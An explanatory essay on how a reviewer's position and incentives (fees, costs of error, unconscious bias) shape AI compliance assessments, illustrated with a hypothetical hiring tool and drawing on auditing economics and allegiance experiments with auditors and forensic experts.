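# Whose side the reviewer is on in AI compliance assessments

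## Who reviews an AI system and whom each reviewer answers to

A compliance assessment is a judgment of whether an AI system, or the company running it, meets a requirement set by law, a technical standard or the company's own policy. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) note in *AIReg-Bench* that regulators and regulated companies both rely on these assessments, and that the European Union's AI Act requires one before a high-risk system goes on the market. Reviewers include company lawyers, paid auditors, officials, academics, journalists and campaigners, and two of them can disagree about the same system. Long before AI, financial auditing and environmental inspection faced the question of how, and how much, a reviewer's institutional position explains such disagreements.

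### Four reviewers of one hiring tool

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores recorded job interviews and ranks the applicants. Employers in one city use the ranking to decide whom to invite. Four people have to judge the tool: the vendor's lawyer, an auditor the vendor pays, an official at the city's regulator, and an advocate for unsuccessful applicants.

| | Vendor's lawyer | Paid auditor | City regulator | Applicants' advocate |
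|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays | The vendor | The vendor, under a contract for this audit | The city, from public money | A charity, union or law firm, from donations, dues or fees |
| What they can see | In principle everything, including drafts and staff | Whatever the contract opens | Complaints, public filings and records the law lets the city demand | Applicants' accounts, published material and the tool's visible outputs |
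| Question they answer | Can we sell this, and on what terms? | Does the tool meet these criteria? | Has anyone broken this rule? | Has the tool wronged these people? |
| Who reads the result | The vendor's managers | The vendor, then perhaps its customers and the public | The vendor, the courts, elected officials | The press, the courts, the regulator |

A vendor's lawyer who clears a discriminatory tool exposes the vendor to lawsuits and may lose the client or the job. If the lawyer instead blocks a sound tool, the vendor loses sales, which colleagues notice much sooner.

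An auditor who is too lenient risks legal liability. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by a US government agency, notes that financial auditors can be liable for false assurance. One contributor argued that if AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. But an auditor who is too strict may lose business, since the vendor can hire somebody else next year.

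A regulator who misses a bad tool may face criticism years later if the mistake is discovered, while one who wrongly accuses a vendor may lose in court. If an advocate misses a fault, clients are left without a remedy, but an unfounded accusation damages the advocate's credibility. Outsiders can also face legal threats whether or not they are right. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions a cease-and-desist order against New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising system, and legal threats from Instagram against the German group AlgorithmWatch.

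### First-, second- and third-party review

Auditors have standard terms for these positions. A first-party review comes from the organisation that builds or uses the system, so the vendor's lawyer is a first-party reviewer. A second-party review comes from an outsider whom that organisation hires or has under contract, such as the paid auditor. A third-party review comes from an outsider with no such contract, such as the regulator or the advocate. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) makes the same distinctions, as does the survey of algorithm auditors that Wright summarises in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022).

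Many authors draw the lines between first, second and third parties differently. Raji and colleagues define third-party auditors as "ostensibly independent parties" engaged specifically to do the audit. Their examples are a non-profit that Facebook engaged to study its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and US drug regulators examining a medical AI tool. The strict definition would make the non-profit a second party. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, uses "third-party assessments" for outside work that its member firms arrange. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts auditors as third parties when the audited company may pay them, since it calls for payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

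The strict definition is more useful for studying how a reviewer's position affects the review, because a contract gives the company leverage over the reviewer. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that a "third-party" audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

Even the strict labels leave out much about a reviewer's independence. In *Assessing AI*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-rights non-profit, Bogen (2025) treats independence as a spectrum. A reviewer's place on it depends on how far the company controls which systems the reviewer examines, which questions the reviewer may ask and what becomes public, and on whether the reviewer wants a lasting relationship with the company. Bogen rates the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements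 with OpenAI and Anthropic as only moderately independent. A government body did the testing, but the parties kept the terms confidential. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with nearly an employee's access, are even harder to place.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence of mind, also called independence in fact, from independence in appearance. XRB, New Zealand's accounting standards body, defines independence of mind as a state of mind that lets a person reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the reviewer's integrity or objectivity had suffered.

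IESBA, the international ethics board for accountants, requires both and lists five threats to them: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Several of these affect the hiring tool's reviewers. The auditor hopes for another contract. The lawyer may have written the vendor's anti-bias policy and now has to judge whether the tool satisfies it. The advocate takes no money from the vendor, but has the job of arguing one side's case.

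Rules for reviewers mostly govern ties that outsiders can see, because nobody can inspect a reviewer's state of mind. New York City's hiring-audit law, for example, excludes auditors with a financial interest in the vendor. Such rules can disqualify a scrupulous auditor and accept one who has no ties but made up their mind beforehand. Researchers can only find out whether a reviewer's position affected their judgment by comparing verdicts on the same material from people in different positions.

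### Audits, model tests and legal opinions

A test of a model produces a measurement. It might show that the hiring tool recommends 30 per cent of women and 36 per cent of men, but not whether that gap is acceptable. An audit compares such facts with a criterion and reaches a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which provides assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit must give an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that the people relying on it can act.

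Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a related distinction on the forum LessWrong between generating facts and analysing evidence, and complains that writers on AI auditing often conflate the two. Bias is much harder to catch in a lenient reading of accurate results than in a false measurement, which another tester can expose by rerunning the test.

Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet these definitions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. Over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals. The review concluded that the audits as a group looked more like evaluations.

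A lawyer writing a legal opinion usually takes the facts from the client, whereas an auditor is supposed to check them. The lawyer applies the law to those facts and sends the answer to the client in confidence. The opinion can therefore be correct about the tool as the vendor described it but wrong about the tool employers are using.

### Why AI leaves so much room for judgment

AI reviewers seldom have a standard as definite as the numerical limit a car inspector applies to exhaust fumes. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a reviewer applying a developer's own policy may have to judge whether a risk is "low". NTIA's suggested audit questions include whether data are of "adequate" quality and whether the developer has reduced risks "to a sufficient degree". In the survey that Wright summarises, only 1 per cent of respondents called existing audit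 standards sufficient, and 7 per cent used a standardised method.

Classifying a system is often easier than judging whether it is good enough. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts classified two open-source systems. All five put a hiring tool in the Act's high-risk class. On a segmentation tool, three said high risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Two of the five commented that the documentation alone could not support the rule that decided the classification.

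*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 automated checkers and found that 10 covered the rules for classifying a system as high risk, but only 4 covered accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In 48 reports collected from eight of the checkers, an average of 65 per cent of the sentences contained hedging, compared with roughly 13 to 23 per cent in the reference texts. Some hedging is appropriate because how the law applies may depend on facts the checker does not have, but the reports often did not specify which facts were missing.

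Marino and colleagues provide the best measure of disagreement. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Three legal experts from a team of six scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance with a given article of the Act) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.651, on a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Disagreement was highest on Article 10, which concerns data governance, and Article 15. One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s for its risk management.

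None of these experts was reviewing on behalf of a vendor or a rejected applicant, yet one tended to give low scores and another high ones. Excluding both raised agreement to 0.786. The experts were a mix of students, graduates and qualified lawyers, so a panel of specialists might agree more. Still, a single disagreement between a vendor's lawyer and an advocate is weak evidence that their positions caused it, because two reviewers with no side to take might also have disagreed.

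### Five points at which position can enter

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading AI developers largely control what reviewers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. Two of these, who tests and who pays, describe the reviewer's position, which can affect the verdict through the question asked, the access given, the standard applied, the reading of ambiguous evidence, and what is published.

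An audit that checks only whether men and women pass at similar rates will not show that a hiring tool is useless at predicting job performance. Raji and colleagues criticise an audit of the hiring company pymetrics because the company helped to frame the auditors' questions. They recommend tying questions to existing law. For instance, asking whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act is more productive than asking "Is there bias?"

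A reviewer's access limits what they can find. Brundage and colleagues list types of access ranging from simple queries to a model's internal workings, training records, board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints. An advocate who sees only the hiring tool's outputs may find equal pass rates and miss that the tool relies on stereotypes to produce them. Bogen raises this danger for outside testing in general. The vendor's lawyer can ask for the internal records, but Bogen notes that legal advisers may resist having such assessments documented, for fear that an investigator will later demand the documents.

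Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply, and the tool recommends 60 of the women and 72 of the men. The rates are 30 and 36 per cent, a ratio of 0.83. The tool passes under a common American rule of thumb, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but a reviewer who insisted on 0.9 would fail it.

Even if the reviewers agree on a threshold of 0.8, the sample is too small to settle whether the true ratio meets it. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.63 to 1.10. The lawyer can point out that the measured ratio clears the threshold, the advocate can reply that the data are compatible with a serious disadvantage for women, and the regulator may decide that the data are inconclusive. All three positions are consistent with the arithmetic. Bogen describes a real dispute of this kind at the lending company Upstart, which reached an impasse with the monitor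 of its fair-lending record over how to account for statistical uncertainty.

Missing evidence raises a similar problem. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI developers, at first gave Google a poor security score because the company disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. But if reviewers make a best guess about what a company hasn't disclosed, companies with bad practices have a reason to stay silent. Kalkar and colleagues would let reviewers return "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records.

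How much of a review outsiders can check depends on what is published. Bogen compares two audits of hiring-technology companies. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA and published its report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not state how much influence HireVue had over the presentation of the findings. The academics who audited pymetrics released their contract, protocol and budget. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results, and the company could not edit the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to apparent conflicts of interest.

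## How a reviewer's position could change the verdict

A vendor's lawyer and an applicants' advocate might disagree about a hiring tool because mistakes harm them to different degrees, because one of them depends on the vendor for income, or because each has come to see the evidence from their own side's perspective. Researchers have developed each of these explanations into a theory, mostly without AI in mind. The theories predict different patterns of disagreement, and a remedy that works if one theory is right may fail if another is.

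### Different costs of error

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: a false alarm, which means failing a sound system, and a miss, which means passing a faulty one. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that the system has a fault. Failing the system is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected cost of failing it is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of passing it is *p* × the cost of a miss. A reviewer who wants to keep expected costs down should declare the system inadequate when passing it would cost more, which happens when

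*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

The right-hand side is the reviewer's decision threshold. The formula assumes that correct verdicts do no harm. Computer scientists use this reasoning to design software for tasks where some errors are worse than others, as Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) describes. Legal scholars apply it to criminal trials. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020) proposes that courts use the standard of proof that minimises the expected social cost of false convictions and false acquittals. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then under the formula a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

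The table applies the formula to the hiring tool, with invented numbers. All three reviewers agree that there is a 30 per cent chance the tool discriminates unlawfully.

| Reviewer | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Expected cost of failing the tool | Expected cost of passing it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company counsel | 4 | 6 | 40% | 2.8 | 1.8 | Pass |
| Regulator | 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.9 | Fail |
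| Advocate | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0.7 | 2.7 | Fail |

None of the three reviewers is biased about the facts. More evidence could end their disagreement, since all three would pass the tool if the probability fell below 10 per cent and fail it if the probability rose above 40 per cent. If reviewers differ only because of what they stand to lose from a wrong verdict, they should disagree only about systems with probabilities in the middle range.

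The formula does not specify whose costs should count. Counsel may ignore harm to applicants who are unlikely to sue, and an advocate may ignore the possibility that employers who lose a sound tool will go back to interviewers who discriminate more. Under the theory, the company's own reviewer can also be stricter than the regulator. If a new fine raised counsel's cost of a miss from 6 to 16, counsel's threshold would drop to 20 per cent, below the regulator's, and counsel would fail the tool.

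### Dependence on the client's fees

Economists who study auditing have concentrated on the reviewer's income. The standard definition of audit quality, from Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), is the market-assessed probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of finding a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting a breach once found. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists DeAngelo's definition as one of the two most cited in the field.

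An insider who found 90 per cent of a hiring tool's faults but reported only 40 per cent of those would reveal 36 per cent of the faults. An outsider with poorer access who found only 50 per cent but reported 90 per cent of those would reveal more, 45 per cent. But if the vendor restricted access further, so that the outsider found only 35 per cent, the outsider would reveal about 32 per cent, less than the insider.

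The same invented figures show that a clean report may be weak evidence that a tool has no fault. If 30 of every 100 tools have a fault and neither reviewer raises false alarms, about 22 per cent of the tools the insider clears are faulty, compared with about 19 per cent of those the outsider clears. DeAngelo's definition also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who condemned every system would score perfectly on it, so on its own it is a poor measure for comparing auditors with advocates.

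Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, summarise DeAngelo's argument that an auditor's chance of reporting a problem depends on future fees from the client. The first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Say the first audit costs 100 and later ones cost 70. Competing auditors expect the later savings, so one might bid 80 for the first year, a practice called low-balling, and keep charging 80. That auditor loses 20 in the first year, earns 10 in each later year and, ignoring interest, breaks even after the third. The auditor loses money overall if the client leaves before then, and gives up a profit of 10 a year if the client leaves later. Managers can therefore press for a favourable report by threatening to change auditors.

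Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much with experience. But an auditor can depend on a client for other reasons, such as consulting work. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do High Consulting Fees Compromise the Independence of CPA Firms?*, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen billed the rubbish-collection company Waste Management about $7.5 million for audits between 1991 and 1997, and $11.8 million for other services. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, charged Andersen with fraud over those audits. Andersen paid a $7 million fine without admitting or denying the allegations. An acting head of the SEC noted that Andersen had regarded Waste Management as a "crown jewel" client, and that until 1997 all of Waste Management's finance and accounting chiefs had worked for Andersen.

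### Reputation and liability as a check

Future fees can also keep an auditor honest, because the auditor has other clients to lose. Suppose each client is worth 10 in future profit, and an auditor caught approving false accounts would lose every other client. Approving one client's false accounts keeps that client's 10. An auditor with 4 other clients risks losing 40, so approval pays unless the chance of exposure exceeds 25 per cent. With 40 other clients, the threshold falls to 2.5 per cent. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. By the same reasoning, an AI audit firm that relies on two or three big developers has little to deter it from approving a false assessment.

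The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's association, made this argument to the SEC when the commission proposed limits on auditors' consulting work. AICPA (2000) wrote that a firm's reputation is its most valuable asset and that compromising one audit would endanger the revenue from all the others. The threat of lawsuits adds to the incentive to audit accurately. *Audit Quality and Auditor Size* (1999) examined whether large auditors are more accurate because they have more reputation to lose or because they have more money for plaintiffs to win. The evidence favoured the second explanation.

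Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested whether auditors go easy on clients they depend on. They noted that no client accounts for much of a giant accounting firm's business, but one can matter a great deal to the local office that signs the report. In their data on 6,747 American companies, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2 per cent of the sales the firm audited nationally, whereas clients averaged around 8 per cent of the sales their local office audited. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the coming year if it was one of the office's larger clients, which is the opposite of what fee dependence would predict.

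This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, but Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, so their comparison could not detect leniency that applied to every paying client. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC as evidence on the proposed limits.

The SEC adopted limits anyway. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* accepts that reputation and liability matter but points out that audits fail despite them. It also cites studies suggesting that the person who makes the decision has different incentives from the firm. A scandal damages the whole firm's reputation, while the income from a client goes mainly to one partner and one office. This objection is stronger than the fact that some audits fail, which would be true under almost any system.

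Punishment is also uncertain. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17 per cent, although they caution that auditors were probably not complicit in all of them. Clients sometimes keep an auditor despite past disputes. Chicago Booth's *Do Audit Firms Care about Reputation?* gives the example of the insurer AIG, whose executives repeatedly rehired PwC although AIG's shareholders had sued the firm and settled with it more than once.

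### Unconscious bias

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that auditors rarely hide faults knowingly to keep a client, and that most audit failures come from unconscious bias. They maintain that this bias usually enters while auditors are forming a judgment, before they decide what to report. They cite experiments that assigned people to opposite sides of a lawsuit to support their claim that people with a stake in a conclusion unknowingly give more weight to the evidence for it. In DeAngelo's terms, the bias lowers the chance of discovery, because the auditor mistakes a breach for an acceptable practice.

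The MIT Sloan Management Review article identifies features of auditing that make this worse. Accounting standards are often vague enough to allow a convenient reading. Auditors know the managers whom a bad report would hurt, but cannot identify the investors who will lose money if the report is too lenient. An auditor can lose the contract immediately over a harsh report, while the harm from a lenient one comes later. Reviewers of AI systems work under similar conditions. For example, a paid auditor deciding whether a hiring tool's accuracy is "appropriate" has probably met the vendor's engineers but none of the applicants.

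In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the gradual version of this process "moral seduction". They give the example of an auditor who, in the first year, accepts a practice at the very edge of the rules. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and objecting would cast doubt on the earlier approval. In the third year the auditor endorses a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and client are actively covering up what they have done. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An investigator who arrived in the fourth year of the example might wrongly conclude that the auditor had been corrupt from the beginning.

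The form of the task matters too. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Financial auditors mostly approve or reject accounts that the client has prepared, and a reviewer who has to accept or reject a developer's finished safety report is in much the same position. A reviewer who has to write an assessment from scratch may be more careful.

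Accountability does not necessarily help. People who must justify themselves to an audience with known preferences tend to look for reasons that will please it, and an auditor's main audiences are the client and the auditor's own bosses. According to Moore and colleagues, accountability encourages self-criticism when people respect the audience's expertise and cannot easily guess its views. They note that Andersen had an internal group meant to provide this scrutiny, but that the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. This fits fee dependence better than unconscious bias, because somebody inside the firm had seen the problem.

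The mechanism should also affect advocates, though neither article is about them. Moore and colleagues cite a finding that even a superficial affiliation with one side leads people to read ambiguous information in that side's favour. An advocate who has spent months with rejected applicants has a much closer tie, and may honestly see discrimination in a gap that chance could explain.

### The profession's replies

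Accountants denied that their financial interests biased them. "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the accountants' institute, told the SEC in 2000. Philip Laskawy, a former chairman of Ernst & Young, said in the Wharton article that independence is a state of mind and that partners would not cut corners for a large fee. An outsider can learn very little from such statements, since an unbiased auditor and an unconsciously biased one would both make them sincerely.

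AICPA's argument about evidence is harder to dismiss. It wrote that no body of studies, court findings or enforcement cases linked consulting work to failed audits, even though regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers had every reason to look for a link. It added that the SEC often proves what a defendant was thinking, so the difficulty of proving what an auditor was thinking did not excuse the lack of evidence. Moore and colleagues respond that this demand for a "smoking gun" assumes deliberate corruption, and that an auditor who never meant to mislead anyone will not leave an incriminating memo. They compare the problem to proving that smoking caused a particular patient's lung cancer.

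The analogy with smoking is fair, but scientists established the danger of smoking by comparing large groups of people, and a theory of unconscious bias needs similar comparisons between reviewers. Moore and colleagues concede that such comparisons had produced conflicting results on consulting fees, and that the evidence on clients' power to hire and fire auditors was only indirect.

In a more recent defence, *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) describe the accuracy of audit opinions as "extraordinarily high", even though the chair of the US audit regulator had called the 46 per cent deficiency rate found in its inspections unacceptable. They estimate that the market value lost when companies disclose material corrections to their accounts is about 0.025 per cent of the market's average annual value. This makes it hard to believe that client-paid auditing is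 broken in general, but it is weaker evidence about close calls. If only 3 in 100 sets of accounts were wrong, an auditor who approved everything would be right 97 per cent of the time, and the loss estimate leaves out errors that nobody has found.

### Telling the explanations apart

A researcher could separate the three explanations by giving the same file to reviewers in different positions and asking each for both a confidential estimate of the probability of a fault and a verdict for the client or the public.

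If only the consequences of error differ between reviewers, their confidential estimates should match, and their verdicts should differ according to each reviewer's threshold. If paid reviewers depend on the client for fees, the estimates should still match, but we should expect those reviewers to soften their reports until the client can no longer dismiss them. Unconscious bias should affect the estimates, even when nobody connected with the client will see them and the reviewer earns a bonus for accuracy. This bias should be largest where the evidence is ambiguous.

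Real reviews rarely allow such a clean test. A dependent auditor might avoid looking for faults, and a test that gives every reviewer the same facts can't detect this. Reviewers may also doubt that their answers will stay confidential.

The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. Disclosure works well when reviewers differ only in their thresholds. If counsel reports a 30 per cent chance of unlawful discrimination along with the verdict, a reader who cares more than counsel about missed violations can reach a different conclusion from the same number. Disclosing fees could also help readers discount a dependent auditor's report, provided they know how much to discount it. But disclosure may backfire when the bias is unconscious. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that advisers can become more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knows about the conflict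 of interest, and that recipients find it hard to correct for the conflict.

Penalties for misses lower a reviewer's threshold for failing a system and offset the value of future fees, so they suit the explanations in which reviewers are knowingly lenient. If the penalties are too high, reviewers will fail sound systems to protect themselves. Penalties should do much less about a bias that reviewers don't know they have. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein told the SEC, "Forget about the likes of better training or stronger sanctions," and urged it to remove the conflicts of interest instead. That may go too far, since a reviewer who expects prompt and expert criticism might check a convenient conclusion more carefully. Moore and colleagues themselves think that countervailing pressures could make auditors more self-critical.

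The most direct way to end a reviewer's dependence on the company's fees is to have someone else pay, although a contract that the company cannot cancel might work about as well. Changing the payer should also weaken unconscious loyalty to the company, but it would not undo friendships with the company's staff or the wish to defend last year's approval. A new payer can also bias the reviewer in the other direction. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal under which companies would insure their accounts against lawsuits and the insurers would hire the auditors. Because the insurers would pay for errors the auditors missed, the auditors would have reason to be strict, and might in time come to see faults where a neutral reviewer would see none.

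## Experiments that gave reviewers a side

If a vendor's auditor approves a hiring tool and an applicants' advocate condemns it, an onlooker cannot tell whether their roles caused the disagreement. People who distrust companies may become advocates, and companies may hire auditors known for leniency. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to a side and giving everyone the same file. The groups start out alike on average, so if their verdicts differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment is the likely cause. Psychologists and accountants have run such experiments with auditors, forensic experts and students, though on company accounts and criminal cases, not AI systems.

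### Auditors told who had hired them

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments. Moore and Bazerman had already argued in print that auditors are unconsciously biased, so they were testing their own theory. The first experiment involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of five years' experience. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases on matters such as when a company should record revenue and whether it should treat spending as an asset or an expense. The researchers chose cases where American accounting rules gave no clear answer.

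Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company. All of them then judged whether the company's accounting complied with the rules and said what the right accounting would be.

Auditors working for the company approved 29 per cent of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21 per cent. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 (p = .037). The gap was modest, with a Cohen's *d* (the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread within a group) of about 0.37.

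The gap in approvals could simply mean that auditors working for an investor set a stricter threshold, because the investor stands to lose money if the accounts are wrong. The second question helps test this, since a stricter threshold should not change an auditor's estimate of the right figure. Auditors' own valuations leaned towards the company when they worked for it, but the difference was not statistically significant. (The article reports p = .081, but its test statistic would give about .046. The reported averages and spreads fit .081 better.) The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the client affects auditors' verdicts, but weaker evidence that the client affects their beliefs.

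Moore and colleagues also varied the order of the two questions, because people may find it easier to approve someone else's figure than to produce a biased one themselves. Making auditors work out their own valuation first had no detectable effect on approvals. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers will be more careful if they form their own view before reading the company's.

All the auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Moore and colleagues think this made them unusually suspicious, which may help explain why they rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts when auditors in practice approve almost all. The title might have made them try hard to be strict with the company that hired them, in which case the true effect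 is larger. It could also have led some to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but each auditor saw only one version of the instructions and had no other role to compare it with.

### Private estimates with a reward for accuracy

The other two experiments tested beliefs more directly. Each had 112 paid volunteers, mostly young adults, who worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each stated what they thought it was worth. Their agents could endorse that figure or suggest changes, and also advised on the most a buyer should pay and the least a seller should accept. The buyer and the seller then negotiated a price.

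The experimenter also asked each agent to write a private estimate, as impartial as possible, that no one else would see. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued E-Settle at $14 million, and agents whose private estimates came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. If agents had knowingly exaggerated to help their clients, they should have dropped the exaggeration here, and the two groups' estimates should have converged.

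| Agents' average figures, in $ millions | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay experiment** | | | |
| Most a buyer should pay | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
| Least a seller should accept | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Private estimate | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| **Closeness experiment** | | | |
| Most a buyer should pay | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Least a seller should accept | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
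| Private estimate | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

In the pay experiment, the agents' private estimates were as far apart as their public advice. In the closeness experiment, the gap between private estimates was somewhat smaller, but sellers' agents still valued the company almost 50 per cent higher than buyers' agents did. The agents seem to have believed most of what they told their clients.

The pay experiment compared three contracts. Some agents received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million the price moved in their client's favour. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 in "future business", awarded afterwards at the client's discretion, to mimic the position of a professional hoping to be rehired. The agents on a flat fee had nothing to gain by favouring their clients and could earn more by being accurate, yet their private estimates were biased too. The form of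 payment made no significant difference to the gap.

Incentives appeared to affect what agents told their clients. About half of those on a flat fee or commission endorsed the client's figure unchanged, compared with 17 per cent of those hoping for future business. The latter group mostly suggested revisions, two-thirds of which urged the client to take a more extreme position.

The experiment had 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, which is too few to rule out anything but a large effect of money on beliefs. The safer conclusion is that paying reviewers a flat fee, regardless of their findings, is not enough to make them impartial.

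The closeness experiment kept pay at a flat $9 and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them but only exchanged paperwork, and others chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Closeness had no significant effect on the gap. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by about $1.4 million, measured from the professors' valuation, while the other agents leaned by $3.5 million. That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance (p = .11).

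The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the pay experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, but those estimates were around $3 million too high. Agents could also bet on their own accuracy. In the closeness experiment, 57 per cent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were.

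The agents read their client's valuation before making their own, and their private estimates followed it. But Moore and colleagues found that the gap between the two sides remained after they adjusted for the clients' figures, so anchoring alone does not explain it. An auditor who starts from an AI developer's finished safety report could be influenced both by the report's conclusions and by being on the developer's side.

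The gaps in private estimates correspond to a *d* of a little over 1, about three times the effect on the professional auditors' approvals. Professional training may explain some of the difference, and so may the task. The agents spent the first part of the session advising a client who was about to bargain, which makes them more like a vendor's lawyer whom the board then asks for a neutral opinion than like an outside auditor. Buyers' agents were at least as far from the professors' figure as sellers' agents were, so there is no reason to think that only the company's side is prone to this bias.

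### Forensic experts working for the prosecution or the defence

The volunteers in the E-Settle experiments knew they were in a study. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tried to convince experienced professionals that the job was real. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training if they came back a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who said they would be scoring sex offenders whom the state might detain in hospital after their prison sentences ended. The lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

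Everyone in fact received the same three main files, taken from real cases, and some also scored a fourth. The experts used two standard instruments. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which is scored from 0 to 40, they had to judge traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R is scored mostly from recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave average PCL-R scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect was *d* = 0.85, which means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a court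 might. In 29 per cent of these pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this an allegiance effect, meaning that a reviewer's judgment shifts towards the side that retained the reviewer, even though the evidence is the same.

The Static-99R scores moved in the same direction but by less. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to the amount of inference each instrument requires. Two experts who read the same criminal record should count the same number of convictions, but they can honestly disagree about whether an offender is remorseful, and feeling that they are on one side can influence that judgment. If the same holds for AI assessments, a client should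 have less influence over an auditor's calculation of a hiring tool's pass rates than over the auditor's opinion on whether its accuracy is "appropriate".

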